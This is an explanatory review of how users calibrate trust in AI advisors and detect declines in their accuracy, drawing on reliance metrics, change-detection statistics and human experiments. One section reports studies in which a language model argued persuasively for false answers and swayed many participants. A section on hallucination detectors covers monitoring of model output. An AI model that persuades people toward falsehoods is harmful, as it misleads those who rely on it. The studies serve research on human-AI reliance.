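# Calibrated trust in AI advisors: how users learn an advisor's changing accuracy and why many miss a decline

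## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

An AI advisor is a system that recommends an answer while a person makes the final decision. Dermatologists consult such systems about skin lesions, endoscopists about growths in the colon, and lay people about whether a video is fake. A person who works with an advisor for weeks forms an idea of how often it is right. Trust is calibrated when this idea, and the person's use of the advice, match the advisor's actual accuracy on the task at hand. The concept predates present-day AI and comes from studies of people operating automated machinery. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), drawing on a 1987 paper by Muir, defines calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

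An advisor's accuracy can change while people are using it, for example because the supplier replaces the model or because new cases no longer resemble the ones the model learned from. Such a change is a reliability shift, whether sudden or gradual, upward or downward. Suppose an advisor's accuracy drops from 90% to 70% and nobody tells its users. It now makes three times as many errors, but each recommendation looks the same as before.

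### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work draws on, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For an advisor whose accuracy changes, it is more useful to define trust narrowly as the user's belief about how reliable the advisor is. Researchers usually measure this belief with a rating.

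Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whether that is following, weighing or rejecting it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate how reliance can differ from trust with a client who distrusts a bank advisor but takes the advice anyway because it is the best option available. A client may also trust the advisor in general but reject a particular tip. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

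Calibration depends on both the user's trust and the advisor's accuracy, so it can change when the user does not. Suppose a user correctly believes that an advisor is right 90% of the time and follows most of its advice. A colleague's story about a bad recommendation may lower the user's trust to 80%, but with a queue of cases waiting, the user relies on the advisor as much as before. When the queue clears, the same user may start working through cases independently and overruling the advisor more often, without trusting it any less. If the advisor's accuracy instead falls to 70%, the user is no longer calibrated, even though their trust and reliance have not changed. A sceptic who had always put the accuracy at 70% becomes calibrated at that point without learning anything, so a good match between trust and accuracy after a decline does not prove that the user noticed the decline.

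The match between trust and accuracy is harder to measure than to define. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with sentences such as "I think I can trust the AI." An average of 4.4 on that scale can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 90%. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer. They asked lay users to judge each of 15 skin-lesion predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, and compared the answers with the model's performance on the cases each person had seen. However, participants barely distinguished between the three judgments.

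Calibration also depends on which accuracy trust is compared with. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but they chose test cases so that it was right on exactly half of them. A participant who concluded that the advisor was right half the time would have been well calibrated to the session but would have underestimated the model's overall accuracy.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the calibration framing because it presupposes known correct answers and a stable reference point, and many decisions that people now bring to AI have neither. A hiker can find out which path is shorter but not, in advance, which one will avoid an injury. The objection is sound for open-ended choices, where "90% correct" has no clear meaning. It is much weaker where every case has an answer that somebody can eventually check. The reference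 point, the advisor's accuracy, may still change, as it does in the fall from 90% to 70%, but it has a definite value before and after.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from older research on human advice. The participant, called the "judge", sees a case and commits to an answer, then sees the advice and either keeps or changes that answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a sequential design of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had 200 people sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Participants rated their confidence before and after the advice and earned 12 cents for each correct decision.

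Experiments differ in whether they give outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after a decision. Schemmer and colleagues gave it for two practice reviews but not for the 16 that counted. In another experiment, which used book and beer reviews, participants learned after every review whether they had been right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed that experiment along with others.

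The first answer shows what the user would have done alone. But Ventura and colleagues point to earlier work in which committing to a judgment before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance, so the standard experiment may make people look more careful than they are when they see the case and the advice together. Researchers who show both at once have to estimate the first answers from a control group that worked unaided, as Berger and colleagues did for some of their datasets.

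### How much advice people take

An example helps distinguish the measures. Suppose a user who is right 75% of the time unaided judges 200 cases with two possible answers while the advisor is 90% accurate, and 200 more after its accuracy has fallen to 70%. The user's and advisor's errors are independent. The user always keeps an answer that the advisor agrees with. When they disagree, the user adopts correct advice 40% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, both before and after the fall.

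| First answer | Advice | Cases at 90% | Final answer matches advice | Cases at 70% | Final answer matches advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 135 | 105 | 105 |
| Wrong | Right | 45 | 18 | 35 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 45 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| All cases | | 200 | 161 | 200 | 143 |

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that a user follows. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the agreement fraction and defines it as the number of decisions that match the system's divided by the total number of decisions. At 90%, the rate is 161 out of 200, or 80.5%. In 140 of those 161 cases, however, the user had given the same answer before the advice appeared.

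The switching rate leaves those cases out by dividing the number of times the user changed an answer to agree with the advice by the number of initial disagreements, here 21 out of 60, or 35%. Other papers may use a different denominator. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as a percentage of decisions, and the same 21 switches would give a rate of 10.5% over all 200 decisions.

For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice:

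weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a user first values a house at 200,000, the advisor recommends 300,000 and the user settles on 240,000, the weight is 40,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the user kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means the user adopted the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when the user overshoots the advice or moves away from it. An average of 0.4 can come either from a user who always moves 40% of the way to the advice or from one who adopts four recommendations in ten and ignores the other six.

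### Appropriate reliance

None of these rates distinguishes good advice from bad. The older method of doing so measures how often users follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. By that measure, the user in the table follows 153 of 180 correct recommendations, or 85%, but 135 of those 153 already matched the user's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the advice confirms the first answer and compute two ratios from the rest.

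Relative AI reliance is how often a user takes the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often a user keeps their first answer when it is correct and the advice is wrong. When the advisor is 90% accurate, the user in the table scores 18 out of 45 (40%) on relative AI reliance and 12 out of 15 (80%) on relative self-reliance. The two figures need to be read together, because a user who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while a user who rejects all advice scores 0% and 100%.

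The ratios can't be calculated for a participant who had no eligible cases, so *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reports them only for participants who had at least one. This is a real restriction when the advisor is good. With an advisor that is 90% accurate, only 7.5% of cases combine a correct first answer with wrong advice. In a block of 20 cases, about one user in five would never face that situation, and most of the others would face it only once or twice.

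Reliance is usually called appropriate when the advice was correct and inappropriate when it was wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition confuses knowing how often the AI is right with deciding what to do in the case at hand. It also produces contradictions. Teams of human and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little, but error counts from the same experiments attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the human and AI disagree. The appropriate level is the one that a rational decision-maker with the same information would show.

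In the table, an advisor with 90% accuracy is right in 45 of the 60 disagreements, or 75%. When its accuracy falls to 70%, it is right in 35 of 80, or 44%. A user who can't tell good advice from bad in individual cases should therefore side with the advisor in every disagreement before the decline and in none afterward.

Schemmer and colleagues set a different standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The user in the table fails this standard while the advisor is 90% accurate, because the user gets only 82.5% of answers right. After the advisor's accuracy falls to 70%, the user behaves the same way but passes, with 77.5% right against 75% unaided.

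### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the problem of telling a faint signal from noise, separates two reasons why someone might take the wrong advice or refuse the right advice. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Bias is a general readiness or reluctance to accept advice of any quality. Berger and colleagues compute both from cases of initial disagreement. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. Then

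discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, a positive c reluctance to accept advice, and a negative c readiness. For the user in the table, H is 40% and F is 20%, which gives d′ = 0.59 and c = 0.55. Those invented rates are not far from real ones: across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice when it contradicted them, and the same formulas turn these averages into a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

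With two possible answers, H is the same number as relative AI reliance, and F is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The formulas use no new data, but they help prevent a misreading. If the user grows warier and now accepts 25% of correct and 10% of wrong advice, relative self-reliance rises from 80% to 90%. Discrimination barely changes (0.61), while the bias against advice rises to 0.98, so a researcher who looked only at relative self-reliance might wrongly conclude that the user had learned to spot errors. The mistake can also run in the other direction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance without measurably changing how often people overrode wrong advice, and it cautions against interpreting the gain as better discernment.

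Guo and colleagues similarly divide lost payoff into a part due to the wrong overall level of reliance and a part due to poor discrimination. Measuring payoff shows when an error matters. When the advisor is 90% accurate, a user who always ignores it is 15 percentage points less accurate than one who always follows it. When the advisor is 70% accurate, a user who always follows it is only 5 points less accurate than one who ignores it.

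### Whether a user noticed

Raees and Papangelis note that most studies score each interaction separately and few look at how reliance develops over time. That development is what matters when an advisor's reliability changes, and researchers assess in three ways whether a user registered the change.

Researchers can ask users directly whether the advisor's accuracy changed. This measures what users can put into words. But being asked may lead users to think that something changed, and those asked only at the end have to rely on memory. Some will answer yes when nothing changed. These false alarms are different from the ones in the formulas above, and measuring how common they are requires a comparison group whose advisor stayed at 90%.

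Repeated trust ratings avoid giving that hint, and they show roughly when a user's opinion changed. But researchers have to decide how large a drop counts as a change of opinion. Ratings also dip after any conspicuous error, including errors by an advisor that is 90% accurate, and having to rate the advisor every few cases probably makes users watch it more closely.

Measuring trust from behaviour requires no extra questions, but the results are easy to misread. In the table, the acceptance rate falls from 80.5% to 71.5% and the switching rate from 35% to 29%, although the user responds to correct and to wrong advice exactly as before. Both rates fall only because the advisor now contradicts the user more often and is less often right when it does. A change in behaviour is a sign that the user noticed the decline only if it appears in the responses to correct advice and to wrong advice, taken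 separately, or in the bias c.

The three criteria can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice (r = .425), which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Some of the disagreement is sensible. A user who is right only 60% of the time unaided, and cannot tell good advice from bad, should keep following an advisor whose accuracy has dropped to 70%. That user may report the decline and lower their rating of the advisor, but rightly change nothing else. Another user may start overruling the advisor after two irritating errors without concluding that it has become worse. A competent user can also keep performing well under unreliable advice without noticing the decline, and Liu treats such performance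 as separate from trust and reliance. Because the same person can count as detecting a decline by one criterion but not another, a figure for the share of users who detect it means little unless the researcher names the criterion and the threshold.

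## How much evidence a decline gives even a perfect observer

Whether a user should have noticed a decline by a given point depends on how much evidence it had produced. A useful standard is an observer who reasons without error, learns after every case whether the advisor was right, and knows that its accuracy starts at 90% and may at some point fall to 70%. This observer sees one case at a time and has to detect the decline as early as possible without raising too many false alarms. Statisticians call this problem sequential, or quickest, change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods, which are used in factory quality control, power grids and epidemic tracking.

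### A running sum of evidence

Call an answer graded if the observer finds out whether it was correct. A wrong answer is three times as likely from an advisor at 70% as from one at 90%, because the error rate is 30% instead of 10%. A correct answer is somewhat less likely. The natural logarithm of each ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, gives the weight of the evidence in units called nats:

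wrong answer: ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) = +1.10

correct answer: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.90) = −0.25

The observer adds these numbers up as the grades come in. One error outweighs four correct answers. While the advisor stays at 90%, the sum falls by about 0.12 nats per answer on average. After accuracy drops to 70%, the sum rises by an average of 0.154 nats per answer (30% of 1.10 minus 70% of 0.25). This average rise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two states, which measures how quickly an observer can tell them apart.

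A plain sum has a serious flaw. Over 500 answers at 90% it would sink to about −58, and after a decline the observer would need nearly 380 more answers just to get back to zero. The CUSUM procedure, which Page published in 1954, solves this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative:

new sum = max(0, old sum + log-likelihood ratio of the latest answer)

An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen threshold. The older Shewhart chart tests each observation separately, which Xie and colleagues say loses information. If each observation is only a right-or-wrong grade, the chart can only sound an alarm at every error or never sound one.

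### From nats to answers

Suppose first that the observer knows when the change would have happened, perhaps because the supplier announced a new version on Monday, and only has to decide whether the new version is worse. For evidence of 20 to 1, the sum has to reach ln 20, or 3.0 nats. At 0.154 nats per graded answer, that takes about 20 answers.

An unannounced decline takes longer to detect because it could have begun at any time, and an unlucky run of errors is more likely to appear somewhere in a long record. A threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 answers between false alarms. Reaching it takes about 45 graded answers after the fall. The figures for a smaller and a larger decline come from the same calculation, which assumes each time that the observer is watching for a fall of exactly that size.

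| Fall from 90% to | Wrong answer (nats) | Correct answer (nats) | Average gain per answer (nats) | Answers needed, moment known | Answers needed, moment unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.69 | −0.12 | 0.044 | 68 | 156 |
| 70% | +1.10 | −0.25 | 0.154 | 20 | 45 |
| 60% | +1.39 | −0.41 | 0.311 | 10 | 22 |

Halving the fall from 20 points to 10 more than triples the number of answers needed to detect it. The starting accuracy also matters. A 20-point fall from 99% to 79% takes only about 15 answers to detect, even if the observer doesn't know when it happened, because errors were rare before the fall.

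These figures are approximate. Dividing the threshold by the average gain is accurate when the threshold is high, but it ignores how far the last error usually carries the sum past the threshold. The delay also varies between runs of cases, with a standard deviation of roughly 27 answers for the fall to 70%, so a perfect observer may well need 25 answers or 70. With right-or-wrong grades, the actual interval between false alarms at this threshold is roughly ten times the guaranteed 1,000 answers. An observer who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 answers could therefore lower the threshold and notice the fall in about 25 answers.

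### The price of speed

No threshold gives both quick detection and few false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated noise whose average shifts very slightly at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner but produced a false alarm at observation 112.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains, however, that the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. In the running example, each tenfold increase in the guaranteed interval between false alarms adds 15 graded answers to the delay, which is 30 answers at a threshold of ln 100, 45 at ln 1000 and 60 at ln 10,000.

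How quickly a user should conclude that an advisor has declined depends on how much accuracy the user would lose by each mistake. A user who is right 75% of the time unaided loses three times as much accuracy by abandoning a good advisor as by following a declined one, so this user should be somewhat slow to conclude that the advisor has declined. A user who is right 89% of the time unaided loses more by following a declined advisor and should be quick to suspect a decline.

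Purpose-built software also falls well short of the ideal. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Each token (a word or part of a word) carried an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence, more than 20 times as much as a graded answer in the running example. The theoretical delay was therefore 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per hundred. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's scoring, which used less than a quarter of the available information.

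### Unknown starting points and slow declines

The perfect observer knows that the advisor began at 90%. A real user has to estimate this, and after 20 graded answers the estimate has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. Small errors of this kind make a decline much harder to detect. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested CUSUM on yes-or-no sequences with both assumed rates off by 0.1 and found that it performed substantially worse than a method that assumes nothing about the starting rate. In the running example, a user who thinks the advisor began at 80% and watches for a fall to 60% gains less than 0.01 nats per answer when the accuracy is really 70%. The sum then has almost no upward drift, so only a chance cluster of errors will set off the alarm.

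Gradual declines are even harder to detect. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 70% over 200 answers. By the hundredth answer it is 80%, but even an observer who knew when the decline began and how fast it would go would have only about 1.6 nats of evidence, or odds of less than 5 to 1. Reaching 6.9 nats takes about 170 answers, and by then accuracy is 73%.

An observer watching for a sudden fall to 70% is also slow to detect a smaller or more gradual decline. As long as accuracy is above 81%, correct answers outweigh errors and the sum keeps drifting back to zero. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) notes that the delay becomes very long when the drift stays negative after a change, as it would if an advisor slipped to 82% and stayed there. In an example from *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), standard methods placed a single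 change near the midpoint of a gradual transition, considerably later than a model designed for gradual change detected its onset.

### How people detect a change of regime

Psychologists have compared people's judgments with those of a perfect observer. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed participants a series of ten red or blue balls. A computer drew them at first from an urn of mostly red balls, but before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants knew this chance, which ranged from 2% to 20%, and the composition of both urns, which ranged from a 60:40 split to 90:10. In the first study, 40 people estimated after each ball the probability that the switch had occurred.

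Participants' answers depended too much on the balls and too little on the system that produced them, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. Where the urns differed most and switches were most common, a blue ball should have raised the median estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. Where the urns were most alike and switches were rarest, a blue ball should have raised it by 6 points but raised it by 2. The perfect observer's reactions therefore differed much more between the two settings than the participants' did. System neglect thus produces relative under-reaction when signals are precise and change is frequent, and relative over-reaction when signals are noisy and change is rare.

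Whether people over-react in absolute terms depends on the task. In the first study, they under-reacted in 11 of 12 conditions. In another, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect observer would have. When they first bet on blue, the chance that the urn had switched was on average 11% with noisy signals and rare change, and 90% with precise signals and frequent change. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give estimates stay too close to their previous number, while a choice between two colours allows no small adjustments.

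Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 series with the same urns and switching probability, and told them after each series when the switch had occurred. System neglect was still clear in the last four series, and most of the improvement came in the conditions with the most precise signals. Li and colleagues link this to how consistent the feedback was, since when signals are noisy, the reaction that would have worked best in one series often fails in the next. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern of under- and over-reaction in 30 people during brain scans.

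### What system neglect predicts for AI advice

A graded answer from an advisor that may have fallen from 90% to 70% is a noisy signal. It carries 0.154 nats of evidence, compared with 0.08 for a ball from the most similar pair of urns and 1.76 for one from the most different pair. Harmful changes are probably also rare. If a supplier replaces the model twice a year and a user handles ten cases a day, fewer than one case in a thousand coincides with a replacement. System neglect therefore predicts that users of such an advisor will tend to over-react, suspecting a decline after two or three errors close together. It predicts relative under-reaction when an advisor is almost always right but changes often, so that a single error should count heavily. The contrast between estimates and choices also suggests that trust ratings may change too slowly while decisions to accept or reject advice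 change too readily.

The prediction extrapolates from the urn studies, whose participants saw every ball, knew both urns and knew that a switch was possible. An AI user may lack all three advantages. Knowing that a change is possible may matter most. In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) asked 30 people to track the share of blue rings in a box, without telling them that it could change. The share rose and fell smoothly over 2,000 draws. Participants' estimates were off by an average of 33 percentage points when a full cycle took 200 draws and 25 points when it took 500, compared with 16 points in an earlier experiment whose four participants had been told about the change. A second experiment varied the instruction and confirmed that it affected how people tracked the share.

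Over-reacting doesn't make people good at detecting a decline either, because someone who responds to every cluster of errors raises alarms both before and after it. In *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, participants were more likely to report a sudden change in a random sequence when one had occurred, but their rate of correct reports was only 23 percentage points higher than their rate of false alarms.

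### When a miss is the user's error

If an advisor's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% unannounced, a user who still believes in 90% after 15 graded answers is not making a mistake, since even a perfect observer would usually be undecided. After about 45 answers, either conclusion is defensible, depending on the user's tolerance for false alarms and on luck. After 100, still believing in 90% is a mistake. The advisor has made about 30 errors by then, and the chance that a 90% accurate advisor would make that many is less than one in a million. If accuracy falls only to 80%, however, 100 graded answers provide just 4.4 nats of evidence on average, and a user who remains unsure is reasoning correctly.

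Some users miss a decline because they wrongly assume that the advisor's accuracy is fixed. They average over all the answers they have seen, which would be the right calculation if accuracy were fixed. After 500 answers at 90% accuracy and 100 at 70%, that average is still 87%. These users could have concluded from the answers that accuracy had fallen, but a supplier who never mentioned that it could change shares the blame.

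All of these counts are of graded answers, not cases. At ten cases a day, a user who learns every outcome gets 45 graded answers in less than a week. A user who learns one outcome in five needs more than a month of working days, and a user who learns none can go for years without the evidence a perfect observer would need.

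## What users can learn with and without feedback

Users who rarely learn whether the advisor was right can still judge it by what they know about the subject, how often it agrees with them, and, for some advisors, how confident it says it is. People use all of this evidence, but most of it is much weaker than feedback on the advisor's answers, and some of it can mislead them.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback. Three of those 10 looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the session. Human-AI teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave feedback, but none of the 10 varied whether participants got it, so the difference may have other causes.

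### Five conversations with an assistant

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did vary it. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students got about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, true or false. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

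The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. A helpful assistant argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one twice, and an unhelpful one never. All four were about questions the participant had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. In the fifth, the assistant always contradicted the participant, and Jones and colleagues measured how often participants switched to its answer.

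In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students followed the same procedure without this feedback. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or none, and to have a conversation or see a bare hint, a single message naming an answer without any argument. In the fourth, 263 adults recruited online all received feedback, and the advisor was either the language model or another participant. The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth round, grouped by the advisor's record in the first four.

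| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | People | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistant | Yes | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, assistant | No | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, assistant | Yes | 106 | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, assistant | No | 97 | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, bare hint | Yes | 103 | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, bare hint | No | 114 | 19% | – | 16% |
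| 4, assistant | Yes | 140 | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 123 | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates are higher in the first two experiments because the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. At that level of confidence, participants switching at random would have adopted the assistant's answer about 40% of the time. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the participant had most confidently answered correctly, so the assistant was always arguing for a wrong answer to someone who was 95% sure of the correct one.

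With feedback, participants in the third experiment gave in to a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and to an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Four wrong answers in a row therefore had no detectable effect on reliance when nobody pointed them out.

Feedback also had a drawback. Participants who had seen the assistant proved right four times accepted a false answer from it 67% of the time, compared with 38% for participants who had heard the same four correct arguments without learning that they were correct. If an advisor's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the users who know its good record best may therefore be the most likely to accept its first new errors.

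Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, participants adopted the model's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the rate was 90%, which was not a significant change. In the first experiment, the rate for the unhelpful assistant fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth as participants received corrections. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these assistants more than they build it up, and that they need feedback for this to happen.

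On the main measure, the track record mattered about as much for bare hints as for conversations. This suggests that participants were mostly learning whether a source tended to be right, and that conversation made the advice more persuasive in addition. Human advisors, however, gained almost nothing from a good record (51% versus 45%). Jones and colleagues suspect that people who had to defend an answer they didn't understand explained it badly even when it was correct.

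In all four experiments the assistant's accuracy was fixed throughout its record, so participants had to learn how good it was but never had to notice a decline. The accuracy levels were also very far apart. Someone who knows that an assistant is either always right or always wrong can tell which from a single graded answer, whereas telling 90% accuracy from 70% takes dozens. Even so, students in the first experiment who had seen the assistant fail four times out of four still took its advice 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so most of the problem was not a failure to learn that it was unreliable.

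### Resisting a false claim without doubting its source

Participants without feedback could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant contradicted them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. This difference disappeared with bare hints, so it probably came from the arguments. Some false positions are hard to defend coherently, and a language model conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend one.

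Yet the participants who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation than those who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Such a person treats each false claim as a disagreement and never counts it as an error. If their advisor became less accurate, they would reject many of the new mistakes without noticing that mistakes had become more common.

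Participants' ratings were slightly more sensitive to the assistant's accuracy than their behaviour was. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the frequency of wrong statements 3.0 on a seven-point scale for the helpful assistant and 4.0 for the unhelpful one. But they also gave the mixed assistant 4.0, and in the third experiment these estimates tracked the assistant's record only when participants had feedback.

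The design made learning without feedback unusually difficult. Every participant had been confidently right on two of the first four questions and confidently wrong on the other two. The helpful assistant contradicted them on the two they had wrong, and the unhelpful one on the two they had right. Either way, the assistant agreed with two of their confident answers and contradicted the other two, so participants could tell the assistants apart only by the quality of their arguments. The experiments therefore show that people don't lower their opinion of a source when its arguments seem weak, but people who know the subject better might still learn something without feedback.

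Older work on human advisors gives some reason to think that people who know a little about a subject can recognize a bad advisor on their own. According to Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants when historical events had happened and found that they could tell good advisors from bad without feedback. Anyone who knows roughly when the US constitution was written can tell that an advisor who dates it to 1450 is wrong. A choice between two options has no such obviously wrong answers, and a fluent explanation may make a poor answer convincing.

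Participants in the conversation experiments were also not paid for accuracy and used the assistant only five times, all in one session. The model had been instructed to mislead them, and its errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's unintentional errors.

### The user's own knowledge

Professionals should be better able to judge advice in their own field. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short patient descriptions with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, of which 10 were correct and 11 deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it before learning whether it was correct.

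The average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjusting for case difficulty and other factors. All participants saw four correct recommendations followed by a wrong one. In one of the two sets of cases, the average rating rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four and dropped to 3.56 on the fifth. Participants gave that rating before anyone had told them the recommendation was wrong, so something in the case itself had made them wary.

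This wariness often failed to change the decision. Across both sets, 28 of the 68 participants accepted that first wrong recommendation, and over the whole study they accepted 50% of wrong recommendations and about 84% of correct ones. The signal-detection formulas turn these rates into a d′ of about 0.98 and a bias c of about −0.49, which means fair discrimination combined with a readiness to accept. (They aren't comparable with values computed from initial disagreements, because participants gave no first answer of their own.)

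The ratings are a limited test of learning without feedback because participants received feedback after every case. A participant rating the tenth recommendation already knew how the previous nine had turned out. The study also did not randomly assign correct and wrong advice to cases, so the particular patients described may explain some of the difference in trust. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that the gap in trust between correct and wrong advice was smaller on cases that participants considered difficult. This would be expected if participants used their own knowledge to recognize wrong advice, and it means that this knowledge helps least on the cases where they most need advice.

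### Errors that look easy to avoid

Without feedback, users can recognise an error only if they know enough to see that the answer is wrong, so the errors they catch are probably concentrated on tasks they find easy. People also tend to read too much into these errors because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI too, a habit that Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. It is reasonable to doubt that a person who fails at simple arithmetic can do algebra, but the same inference about an AI holds only if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI.

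Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT 3.5's performance with people's predictions of it, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its failures were unrelated to how difficult the problems were for humans, measured by the share of adults who got each one wrong. Participants, however, predicted a success rate of about 90% on the problems that people found easiest and 65% on the hardest.

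In the main test of learning, about 800 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. A failure lowered their estimate more if the other problem was easy for humans, and a success raised it more if that problem was hard. Difficulty had a modest effect after a failure. The estimate fell by 0.076 points less for every point by which the failed problem was harder for humans, so it fell about 5 percentage points less for the hard problems in the experiment than for the easy ones. The corresponding difference for successes was about 13 points. Neither difference was justified in this setting, because a failure on an easy problem was no stronger evidence of ChatGPT's overall accuracy than a failure on a hard one.

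The reaction was stronger with a real product, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its failed answers. All were equally useless, but some errors were understandable and others were ones no person would make. When a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, an understandable error was to explain where in the car to install one, and a strange error was to recommend baby food. Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the strange errors. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful.

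Feedback doesn't reliably correct this habit. Participants in another experiment chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI. After each choice they learned whether it had succeeded, but not how the alternative would have done. The AI was better on the problems that were hard for humans and worse on the easy ones. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with a human-like AI still chose the AI for both types of problem. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as a neutral "black box", the figure was 15%.

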